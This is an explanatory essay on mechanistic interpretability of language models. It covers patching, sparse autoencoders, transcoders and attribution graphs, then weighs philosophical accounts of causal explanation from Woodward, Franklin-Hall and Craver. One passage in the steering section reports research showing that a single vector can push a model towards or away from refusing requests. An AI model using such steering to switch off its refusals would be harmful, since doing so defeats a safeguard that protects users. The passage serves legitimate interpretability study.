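# How to describe the causal structure inside neural networks: general causal claims, named mechanisms and the limits of short explanations

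## What is inside a neural network, and what do researchers call its parts?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers design the layout of those steps, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers used in them. It runs the network on many examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit. As a result, anyone with a copy of the network can look up every number in it and still not know why it gets one question right and another wrong.

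Interpretability is the field that tries to supply the missing explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes its mechanistic branch as the study of how a model computes its behaviour, which means looking at internal values as well as outputs. Such an explanation has to identify causes inside the network, but researchers disagree about what sort of cause to identify. One approach is to state a general dependence, namely that changing one thing changes another under certain conditions. Another is to divide the network into parts and say what each part does. Both approaches use the same terms, several of which have more than one meaning.

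### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are learned during training and stay fixed afterward. The network computes activations from its weights and a particular input, so they differ from one prompt to the next.

Text enters in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of "camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The network swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each token position. Every layer computes something from the total and adds its result back in. After two layers the stream at one position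 holds

h₂ = x + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where x is the token's starting vector, a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the attention heads in each layer, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this a little, and most analyses fold it into the weights.) At the end the network multiplies the final total by one more matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

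The additive form makes the network easier to analyze. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers pass their results to one another. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. But *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that the additive form also makes it harder to trace a later effect back to a particular neuron, because the neuron's output is added to everything already in the stream.

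Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. It then adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. In a sentence about Dallas, a head at the last word might draw mostly on "Dallas" and so copy something about the city to the position where the network has to produce its answer. Elhage and colleagues showed that the calculation splits into two parts, with the query and key weights determining which positions the head draws on and the value and output weights determining what it copies from them. The heads in one layer run in parallel, and each uses a small slice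 of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds in a small model or tens of thousands in a large one.

Feed-forward blocks, also known as multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, consist of neurons and work on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the original design replaces negative values with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how much of a fixed output vector the neuron adds to the stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have already added their output to the stream. This is one reason to doubt that each number in the stream has its own meaning.

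### Changing a value to find a cause

Activations alone show only correlations. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To find out whether a network uses a value, researchers change the value and observe what happens downstream.

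The crudest such change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network then fails at a task it could do before, the component mattered for that task. As with lesion studies in neuroscience, the drop in performance is hard to interpret when many components contribute to the same task, because damaging one disturbs the others.

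Activation patching replaces a value with one from a different input. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the network on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The researcher then runs "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". Finally the researcher runs the German prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the French run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that makes a difference to the answer. The usual measure is

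effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some number taken from the output, such as the gap between the logits of "Berlin" and "Paris". Repeating this for every head and block gives a map of where the relevant information sits. A finer version, path patching, overwrites only what one component passes to one other component and leaves its remaining connections alone.

Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a network's activations while it runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single vector could move a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such success does not show that the vector is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

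None of the three methods directly reveals what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that a head is relevant to an answer, but several accounts of what the head does may fit the same result. To tell them apart, a researcher has to specify which operation the head supposedly performs, then work out where a change should and should not have effects.

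### One completion, explained twice

A language model given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" continues with "Austin". The prompt mentions neither Texas nor Austin, so something inside the network has to connect Dallas with Austin.

One way to explain this is with a causal generalisation, a statement that changing one variable changes another across a range of conditions. It need not include how the change happens. The notion of cause here comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In Millière and Buckner's summary, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. A causal generalisation about "Austin" might be that the completion depends on which state the named city is in, so if the prompt names a city in another state, the model gives that state's capital,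 however the question is worded. The variable could also be a value inside the model that represents the state, in which case changing that value would change the capital to match. Researchers can test either statement, and may find that it holds for large cities but fails for small ones.

The other way is to describe a mechanism. Most philosophers start from the definition by Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in which a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they produce the phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes interpretability researchers as looking for mechanisms in this sense. An explanation of this kind has to identify the parts, what each one does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) offers one for Claude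 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, in which internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin".

The generalisation about prompts could be true even if the account with Texas in the middle were false. This would happen if the model had simply stored a table of cities and capitals, with Dallas next to Austin. The generalisation also covers Miami and Seattle, while the mechanism, as stated, covers one prompt. The line between the two explanations is not perfectly sharp, because each link in the mechanism is itself a small causal generalisation (strengthening the Texas features raises the score of "Austin"). The mechanism adds a claim about which parts stand in these relations, and in what order.

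Researchers in the field usually use "mechanism" more loosely than the philosophers do. Barez and colleagues apply it to any organisation of activations, units or transformations that together produce a behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that different papers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" to refer to different quantities, which makes results hard to compare.

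### What counts as a feature

The term "feature" causes the most trouble. In the simplest usage, a feature is a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is high whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and raising or lowering that activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. A researcher may then call that neuron the blue feature.

Researchers now more often use "feature" to mean a direction in activation space. The residual stream at one position can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of axes, and a direction in that space need not line up with any of them. The dot product φ·h measures how strongly a direction φ is present in an activation h, and adding a multiple of φ to h steers the model. Directions suit the residual stream because no operation there singles out the axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space,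 along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The axes do matter among the neurons of a feed-forward block, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

A feature can also be an entry in a dictionary that a second network has learned, in which case it consists of a direction and a rule for when that direction counts as active. In diagrams of a model's computation, a feature is a node that represents one dictionary entry active at one token position on one prompt. "The Texas feature" could mean any of these. A result about one does not automatically apply to the others, because a neuron and a dictionary entry that are both active on text about Texas may have quite different effects when a researcher changes them.

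Researchers also disagree about what counts as a feature. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the model's representations a feature and treat whether it means anything as a separate question. Barez and colleagues require the structure's activation both to predict some concept and to have a causal effect on it. If the day of the week could be read off a direction that had no effect on the model's output, that direction would be a feature only under Joshi and colleagues' definition.

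So far, "feature" has meant something inside the network. But researchers also use the word for things outside it, such as fur, a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams collected examples of this in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). One of his sources, a 2022 paper on toy networks by Elhage and others, uses the word both ways. They write that each neuron in an ideal image classifier "would fire only in the presence of a specific visual feature", meaning something in the picture. Elsewhere they write that curve detectors turn up reliably in good vision models "and so are a feature", although a curve detector is part of the network.

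Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the coast they trace is the content. Whether an image model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Whether it does so with single neurons or with directions across many of them is a question about vehicles, and answering it doesn't settle the first question. In the Dallas case, the vehicle is some pattern of activation, and its content might be Texas, American states in the South, or whatever tends to appear near the word "Texas". Researchers can intervene only on the vehicle, for example by overwriting the pattern of activation.

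One reader of Williams's post thought this mix-up was fairly harmless and pointed out a subtler one, which confuses features found from the statistics of activations in one place with features found from their effect on the whole computation. The distinction matters for the most widely used method of finding features.

### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Individual neurons are often poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several things with no apparent connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The superposition hypothesis, one proposed explanation, holds that a network represents many more things than it has dimensions by giving each thing a direction and letting the directions overlap. Each neuron would then contribute to many directions and so respond to several things. The hypothesis has shaped much of the field, but it remains unproven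 for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three directions at 120 degrees to one another. If only one of them is active, at strength 1, its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative numbers to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If two are active together at strength 1, they interfere, and each registers only ½. The arrangement therefore works as long as few directions are active at a time. This is a reasonable assumption for language, since any given topic, such as Texas, is absent from most sentences. Interference can be far milder in a space with thousands of dimensions, because a very large number of directions can be almost perpendicular to one another.

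If networks do store information like this, one can try to unpack it by writing each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained for that purpose on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for every entry on the list:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

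ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is one direction, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The list is several times longer than h itself. Training adjusts W, b, D and c so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over activations from a large collection of text:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries, and the number λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a shorter description. Penalising the number of active entries would be preferable, but that count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. With the penalty on total strength, the autoencoder could shrink all its strengths and lengthen the columns of D to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Researchers therefore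 usually fix the length of each column at one. Even then, the penalty pulls the strengths of entries that should be active below their proper values. A common variant, the Top-k autoencoder, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths. Published values of k are commonly between 32 and 150.

This loss trains the autoencoder to find directions that can rebuild each activation with only a few active entries. It doesn't measure what the directions mean or how the model later uses the activation. A person or an automated pipeline labels each entry afterwards by looking at the passages on which it is most active and guessing what they have in common. In the philosophers' terms, the directions found in training are candidate vehicles, and each label is a separate hypothesis about content.

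A sparse autoencoder also describes activations at one place only. It can register that a Texas direction is present after a feed-forward block, but it gives no account of how the block put it there. A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. Its encoder takes the input to the block, and its decoder has to predict the block's output:

loss = ‖h_out − (Dz + c)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|, with z = ReLU(Wh_in + b)

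Each entry now links a condition on the block's input to an effect on its output, so the transcoder can replace the block rather than only redescribe its results. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry computed at one layer may contribute to the output of the feed-forward block in that layer and in every later layer. If the network carries the same information through ten layers, a single entry can replace ten near-copies. This requires a decoder for each layer and another for every pair of an earlier and a later layer. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

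### How "circuit" changed its meaning

A neural network can be treated as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a set of these components and connections that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. This definition doesn't specify what counts as a node, and researchers' choices have changed over the years.

In 2020, Olah and others used the word "circuit" in describing image classifiers, where weights connect detectors for edges and curves to detectors for ears and wheels. A year later, Elhage and colleagues applied it to transformers, starting with the inside of a single attention head. Their query-key circuit is the chain of weight matrices that determines where the head attends, and their output-value circuit is the chain that determines how a token affects the output once the head attends to it.

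Researchers have also found circuits that span several heads. The best-known is the induction circuit, which needs two heads working together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer copies information about each word to the position after it, so the stream at "sat" includes information about "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer compares its query with the keys at earlier positions, finds the best match at "sat", and raises the score of "sat" as the next word.

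For some years, the nodes of a typical circuit were heads and feed-forward blocks, which are components of the architecture itself. Researchers picked a task, wrote a dataset of prompts for it, and searched for a small subgraph that preserved the model's performance. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 for sentences in which the model has to name the indirect object. ACDC automates the search. It works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and deleting any edge whose replacement changes the score by less than a chosen threshold. The finished diagram consists of items such as "head 9 in layer 6", and researchers still have to work out what each one does.

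Learned features gave researchers nodes that already had descriptions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and used this replacement model to draw attribution graphs, each covering a single prompt. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making such graphs, the nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features, the candidate output tokens and error nodes. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To compute an edge between two features, the method takes the strength of the earlier feature, follows its output vector through the residual stream and the attention heads to the later feature's position, and measures how closely the result aligns with the direction the later feature responds to.

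The error nodes hold the part of the original blocks' output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. With them, the graph can match the original activations on that prompt exactly. Barez and colleagues report that without any such correction, the replacement for an 18-layer model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. The method also holds fixed how much each head attended to each earlier position. This makes the contributions add up, but it also means the graph doesn't show why a head attended to "Dallas". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as a partial view of the steps that lead to an output.

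The word "circuit" has changed in scope as well as in the parts it refers to. A circuit of attention heads usually concerns a task, and researchers judge it by how well it performs over a whole dataset. An attribution graph concerns one input, and attention heads, which used to be the nodes, are now part of the connections between nodes. A head-level circuit for naming state capitals and an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt could both be correct without sharing any internal nodes.

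## What makes one causal explanation better than another?

If two explanations of the same behaviour are both true, we need a criterion other than truth to choose between them. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what makes one better, mostly using cases from biology and psychology. Researchers in those fields explain things by citing cells, beliefs or animal populations, even though physics could in principle supply far more detail. These shorter explanations may just be a convenience for people who can't cope with the longer ones, or they may be better in some way that would still matter to someone who could.

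### Questions about what would have happened

James Woodward proposed the best-known standard for explanations. On his view, an explanation of an event needs a true causal generalisation and a statement that the cause was present in this case. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) gives the example of Andrew, who has just sneezed. Direct sunlight makes him sneeze, as it does many people, and he was just in direct sunlight. These facts explain the sneeze because they show what would have happened if things had been different, namely that he wouldn't have sneezed in the shade.

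Anything that can take at least two values counts as a cause if some intervention on it would make a difference in some circumstances. Most events therefore have a vast number of adequate explanations. To rank them, Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock suggested in 2003 that an explanation is deeper the more questions it answers about what would happen under such interventions.

Woodward and Hitchcock's standard seems to reward detail without limit. Franklin-Hall compares two explanations of why a car sped up. One mentions only that the driver pressed the accelerator, while the other traces the connections between the engine's parts. Someone with the second explanation can answer every question the first one answers, and can also work out what would have happened if the link between pedal and speed had failed. The second explanation is therefore better by this standard, and an explanation at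 the level of atoms would be better than both.

The argument depends on the longer explanation containing the shorter one, which is often not the case for explanations of neural networks. The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt helps predict what would happen if a researcher suppressed the Texas features, while the generalisation about states covers other cities. Each answers questions that the other doesn't, so counting questions won't quickly show which explanation is better.

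### How specific should a cause be?

Woodward later added further requirements, usually introduced with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Most people think "because the target was red" is a better explanation than "because the target was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Woodward's requirement of proportionality is meant to capture this. Different values of the cause should go with different values of the effect, and the description of the cause shouldn't include distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

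Franklin-Hall pointed out that proportionality, as Woodward had defined it, does not always give a reason to prefer red to scarlet. The result depends on what scarlet is contrasted with. If the alternative is "any other colour", the scarlet explanation is misleading, because crimson would also have made the pigeon peck. But if the alternative is cyan, the scarlet explanation satisfies the definition perfectly, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan.

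Requiring the cause to cover all the circumstances in which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck would favor red versus not-red over scarlet versus cyan, but it would also favor long lists of alternative causes. Suppose this pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum. The most complete cause is then "a red target, or food, or tickling, or brain stimulation", which explains hardly anything about why it pecked this time. Similarly, if foxes have multiplied and rabbits have become scarce, this requirement replaces the foxes with a list that also includes floods, hunters, influenza and collapsing warrens.

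Woodward's other requirement, stability, does not solve this problem. A causal relation is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions, and the long list depends on many. For example, the red target works only in decent light, and the food may need moving air to carry its smell. But one can write these conditions into the list ("a red target in decent light, or food in moving air"). Then nothing in the background could disrupt the relation, and the explanation meets every requirement but explains almost nothing. Franklin-Hall compares it to Molière's joke that opium supposedly makes people drowsy because of its "dormitive virtue".

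Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionists already have a reason to reject the list, because they think the point of an explanation is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome. If I know that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, I know to swap the target for a blue one. If I know only that it saw red or got food or got tickled, I don't know which of these to remove.

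Proportionality seems a good answer to the problem of the list. It doesn't help with the car, because it compares coarser and finer descriptions of the same cause. As Franklin-Hall points out, it has no obvious application when the rival explanation describes the inner workings of a mechanism.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts that the old definition of proportionality was inadequate and takes a different approach to detail. He counts only explanations that someone has set out. Perhaps share prices follow from fundamental physics, but nobody has produced the derivation, so physics doesn't yet explain them. Woodward's other example is superconductivity. Richard Feynman had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows, but he said in the 1950s that he didn't understand it. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later explained it by showing what it depends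 on.

This reply is weaker for neural networks than for stock markets, because anyone with the weights can write out the entire computation and rerun it with any value changed. Woodward also allows that a derivation can count as set out even if no human can follow it, so a complete printout of the arithmetic seems to qualify. If the printout is still a poor explanation, it must be for some other reason.

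Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance is more promising. The target's exact shade matters on its own, but once we know that the target is red, the shade doesn't help us predict whether the pigeon will peck. *Autonomy generalised* extends the idea to partial cases, in which a higher-level fact makes only some of the lower-level details irrelevant. An explanation can safely omit details that are irrelevant in this way. But most short explanations also omit details that matter a little, and those omissions need a different justification.

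### The most stability for the least information

Franklin-Hall's *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* offers one answer, and begins with an optical illusion. A Hermann grid is a pattern of black squares on a white background. Most people see grey smudges where the white lines cross. The textbook explanation, which has rivals, attributes the smudges to how cells in the retina interact. Each light-sensitive cell excites the ganglion cell at its own position and inhibits the neighbouring ones. A ganglion cell at a crossing has bright lines on four sides, so it receives more inhibition than a cell partway along a line, which has them on two. It therefore fires less, and the crossing looks darker.

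This explanation treats every cell as a black box with inputs, outputs and no workings, although what happens inside the cells also makes a difference to what the person sees. Franklin-Hall's "stop problem" is to explain why leaving out those workings could improve the explanation. Her "carving problem" is to explain why the usual boxes are better than boxes drawn around clumps of cells, or around regions that cut across several cells. An explanation using those other boxes could still describe real causal relations.

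Her solution starts from all the influences on an event, however faint. These include the relevant laws of physics and almost everything that happened beforehand. In her example, even a wombat wandering the Australian outback has a minute influence on her sneeze. A package of causal influence is a partial description of this total. It leaves out some influences, describes others less precisely, or does both. It might replace "travelling at 35 miles an hour" with "travelling at over 30", merge a mass and a velocity into a momentum, or merge the energies of countless molecules into a temperature. There are an enormous number of possible packages, most of them useless.

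How much a package assumes is measured by the number of ways the world might have been that it rules out. Suppose someone put a ball down on the inside of a bowl, and it is now at the bottom. "It started somewhere inside the rim" rules out far fewer possibilities than the exact starting position does, so it assumes less.

Each package also delivers something, namely a contribution to making the event bound to happen. To measure this, Franklin-Hall imagines a range of worlds that differ from ours by a limited number of small physical changes, such as an atom in a slightly different place. Let them all run forward under the actual laws and count the ones in which the event occurs. That number is the baseline stability. Now take the same worlds and, wherever the influences in the package are missing, insert them by a small miracle. Let the worlds run on and count again to get the construct stability.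 Then

stability boost = construct stability − baseline stability

The best explanation is the set of facts with the highest ratio of added stability to the detail it requires. The ball's exact starting position takes a lot of detail to specify and adds almost no stability, because the ball would have rolled to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim.

To see how the sum works, suppose there are 1,000 nearby variations on what happened, and the event occurs in 300 of them. Package A is short and package B is long.

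| Package | Cost | Variations in which the event occurs | Stability boost | Boost ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 900 | 600 | 120 |
| B | 50 | 990 | 690 | 13.8 |

Package B secures the event more firmly than A, but its 45 extra units of cost add only 90 variations, or two per unit, so A is easily the better explanation. Franklin-Hall answers the stop problem by granting that the detailed explanation delivers more but denying that this makes it better.

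We have to subtract the baseline from delivery before dividing by cost. Otherwise an irrelevant package with a cost of 1 would get credit for the 300 variations in which the event happens anyway, and its score of 300 would beat A's 180. Franklin-Hall (2015) remarks in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* that subtracting the baseline doesn't affect how the candidates rank. This is true if they are ranked by delivery alone, but not if they are ranked by the ratio of delivery to cost.

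The same sum also separates causes from background conditions. People explain a forest fire by mentioning a dropped cigarette and leave out the oxygen, though the fire needed both. The cigarette might easily not have fallen, so putting it back makes a large difference. Oxygen is present in nearly all the nearby variations, so it rarely needs putting back and the boost is close to zero. Franklin-Hall then considers a fire in a factory whose equipment removes oxygen from the air. Oxygen could easily have been absent there, so its presence helps explain the fire.

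Short explanations do well when the system is robust, as many biological systems are. A neuron will fire in all sorts of conditions once it has received enough neurotransmitter, so citing the concentration alone is a short and effective explanation. A less robust system might have no short package that delivers much. Two packages can also tie, if one is longer than the other and delivers proportionally more. Franklin-Hall welcomes such ties, because scientists in different fields do give different explanations of the same event.

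### The case for opening the box

In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens starts with a detailed causal model of an event and makes it as abstract as possible, as long as one can still derive the event from it by following the causes in order. The factors that remain are the ones that made a difference to the event. This procedure seems to favor short explanations, but Franklin-Hall reports that Strevens also requires a complete explanation to include the underlying mechanisms, and that a model with black boxes is therefore never the best one.

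The ball in the bowl shows where Strevens and Franklin-Hall disagree. Strevens could presumably drop the exact starting position, since the ball ends up at the bottom regardless. He would have to keep the curve of the bowl, because his explanation has to show how the ball got there, and its descent can't be derived without the curve. Franklin-Hall's explanation picks out what could easily have been different. The curve probably counts as background in her sum, since hardly any of the nearby variations involve a differently shaped bowl.

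Carl Craver and David Kaplan, philosophers who champion mechanistic explanation, discussed how much detail an explanation needs in a 2020 paper, *Are More Details Better?*. According to Siegel and Craver's *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (2023), Craver and Kaplan think a model can leave out some details of a mechanism, and that adding more doesn't always make it explain more. But they think a model meant to explain how something works has to reveal at least part of what is inside it. A model that gives only the inputs and outputs just redescribes the thing to be explained.

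This might seem to rule out explaining anything with a bare regularity, and critics of the mechanists have taken it that way. Siegel and Craver say that the critics have run two questions together. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. Someone who wants to know why can cite the hair dryer and the ideal gas law,

pV = nRT

which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. That is a perfectly good causal explanation, with no molecules in it. But suppose the question is why gases expand when heated. The law is now useless as an explanation, because it only puts the same fact more precisely. One has to describe the molecules and what they do.

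Siegel and Craver call the first kind of explanation etiological, because it cites earlier causes, and the second constitutive, because it cites the workings of the thing itself. An etiological explanation still needs a causal regularity. High tide regularly follows low tide, but preventing a low tide while leaving the moon where it is would not prevent the high tide.

Part of the dispute over short explanations disappears once it is clear what is being explained. "The completion depends on which state the city is in" can help explain why a language model wrote "Austin" on a particular occasion, but it can't explain why the completion depends on the state, because that is what it asserts. Franklin-Hall developed her account for explanations of particular events. She expects it to extend fairly easily to regularities, but leaves that for later. It may be harder than she expects, because if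 Siegel and Craver are right, a package with no inner workings could have an excellent ratio and still fail to explain why a regularity holds.

An abstract mechanism also differs from a black box. One of the critics' examples is a model of memory in which a network of simple units recovers a whole memory from a fragment. The model leaves out most of what is known about real neurons, but Siegel and Craver say it would still give a constitutive explanation, if a thin one, provided that the brain's memory system is organised in roughly the same way.

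Adding facts about a system's internals doesn't guarantee an explanation, though. Siegel and Craver imagine research on a brain region that may be involved in completing memories. People can no longer complete memories after surgeons remove it, but the cause could be swelling in a neighbouring region brought on by the operation. Stimulating it brings back whole memories, but the activity may spread to another region that completes them. Both results correctly describe what an intervention does, but neither shows that this region is part of the mechanism. Ablations in neural networks face the same difficulty.

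The mechanists also have to say what counts as a part. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, invents a deliberately silly model that divides a neuron into four chunks of equal length. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter. Every causal claim in this model is true, but no neuroscientist would accept it as an explanation.

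Franklin-Hall applies Craver's tests for genuine parts to quarter-neurons, and they pass. Scientists can detect the quarters' properties with several kinds of instrument, and can manipulate one quarter and see changes elsewhere. The quarters exist in healthy cells, and the properties that matter for passing on the signal are as stable as the neuron's own behaviour. They also pass a more elaborate test, which requires that changing the part can change what the whole does and that activating the whole can change what the part does. A philosopher who defines genuine parts as the ones scientists use is only reporting what scientists do.

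On the causal economy account, an explanation that divides a system badly should require more information. Franklin-Hall considers explaining a neuron's release of neurotransmitter by citing the state of its cell body a moment earlier. Specifying that the cell body was in the middle of firing would require describing numerous ion channels and the difference in ions across the membrane. It takes less information to say that the neuron had been exposed to enough neurotransmitter.

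Under Franklin-Hall's rules, using a short label such as "the first quarter is active" doesn't lower an explanation's cost, because the label has to be translated into the physical conditions it stands for before the cost is worked out. The same rule would apply to "the Texas feature is active", a short phrase for what may be a very particular pattern of numbers. Franklin-Hall doesn't work out whether the translated quarter-neurons would cost more than the usual parts.

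### Who sets the terms of the trade?

The ratio depends on several choices that the account doesn't settle. One is the range of nearby variations, which requires deciding how far back the small changes begin and how many of them to allow. Franklin-Hall acknowledges in a footnote that if the range is wide enough to include forests without oxygen, the oxygen starts to explain the forest fire after all. She describes both choices as conventional and isn't troubled by this, since scientists do limit how far back they look and how different a world they consider.

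Franklin-Hall is more critical of similar choices in other people's theories. Suppose a fruit fly's genes and the temperature at which it grew up were both necessary for its red eyes. According to one rival account, biologists cite the genes when comparing the fly with genetically different flies, and the temperature when comparing it with flies raised in warmer or cooler conditions. Franklin-Hall objects that this makes the choice of cause depend entirely on a comparison that people often don't state, and that a defender can adjust the comparison to fit whatever biologists say. Her own account would be open to the same objection if nobody stated the range of variations. Its advantage is that once someone has fixed the range, the system itself determines which packages do well. For a neural network, one would have to state which prompts and which internal changes count as nearby.

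The measure of cost is less settled than it looks. If, again with invented numbers, a million situations were possible before the event, package A might leave 100,000 of them open and package B 1,000. Taken literally, Franklin-Hall's definition gives A a cost of 900,000 and B a cost of 999,000, which is 11% higher. If the stability boosts are 600 and 690, as before, B's boost is 15% larger, so the long explanation comes out better.

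Information theorists would instead count the yes-or-no questions needed to narrow the possibilities that far. A needs about 3.3 questions and B about 10, and the short explanation scores clearly better. The definition alone therefore doesn't guarantee that short explanations score better. Franklin-Hall allows the trade to be stated in different "currencies". She also assumes that the possibilities can be divided up in some suitable way so that they can be counted.

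A ratio may not be the right way to combine the two quantities. If we add a package C to the original table, with a cost of 1, and it raises the number of variations in which the event occurs from 300 to 450, its boost and its ratio are both 150. C then ranks above A, whose ratio is 120, even though the event still fails to happen in more than half of the variations with C in place. That ranking is strange for an account that is supposed to find the factors that made an event bound to happen.

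Other rules avoid it. One could choose the lowest-cost package that secures the event in at least a set share of the variations. For example, a threshold of 85% would select A, while 95% would select B. Or one could subtract a multiple of the cost from the boost. Then A wins if each unit of cost counts for somewhat more than two variations, and B wins if it counts for less.

Franklin-Hall doesn't claim to know the correct weighting. She suggests that studying the trade-offs scientists make might reveal it, and she accepts that the answer may depend partly on human abilities and interests. But she insists that the "sweet spots", where a little information adds a lot of stability, are features of the world. The invented numbers partly support her. Each extra unit of information adds more than 110 variations going from C to A, but only two going from A to B. This sharp drop doesn't depend on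 the rule used to choose a package, though it doesn't determine which rule to use.

The pigeon's list, "red target or food or tickling", is a problem here too. It is economical because it rules out so little, and it may secure the pecking very well. To exclude such lists, Franklin-Hall borrows a further condition from Strevens. It must be possible to get from any situation that fits the description to any other by gradual physical changes, without passing through one that doesn't fit. The condition is sensible, but it isn't part of the trade-off between how much a description rules out and how stable it makes the effect, so that trade-off alone doesn't solve the carving problem.

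A different objection concerns backup causes. An event's actual cause may be fragile while a reliable backup stands ready to produce the same result. Since the backup makes the event more stable, the sum may favour it over the actual cause. Franklin-Hall replies that the backup usually resembles the actual cause. Biologists, for example, cite the concentration of neurotransmitter around a cell and don't care which molecules reached it first. She admits that the account may pick the wrong cause when the two are very different, but she thinks such cases are rare in science. Her reply depends on their being rare, so it would be weaker for a system with many dissimilar backups.

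A sceptic could suspect that we prefer short explanations because human minds are limited. Franklin-Hall answers that brevity matters only because it helps to isolate the most important causes. Why should those causes be the ones that explain? She says that every theory of explanation eventually faces a question like this. We can judge rules of inference by whether they lead to true beliefs, but we have no independent grasp of what full understanding would be. She therefore judges theories of explanation by how well they fit the explanations that scientists give.

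That test works best in a field with settled explanations. Neuroscientists have good reasons to treat cells as units, so a theory that recommended quarter-neurons instead would be doubtful. Interpretability researchers still disagree about which units to use, so they have far fewer settled explanations to check a theory against.

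## Can a few generalisations explain a network's behaviour without naming its parts?

Machine-learning researchers do agree on one kind of explanation, which is how they built the network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Students learn to understand the code in an ordinary deep learning course, but nobody understands the weights in the same way. They conclude that a network's objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve), learning rule (how the weights change in response to examples) and architecture explain it better than its connections or the tuning of its units do.

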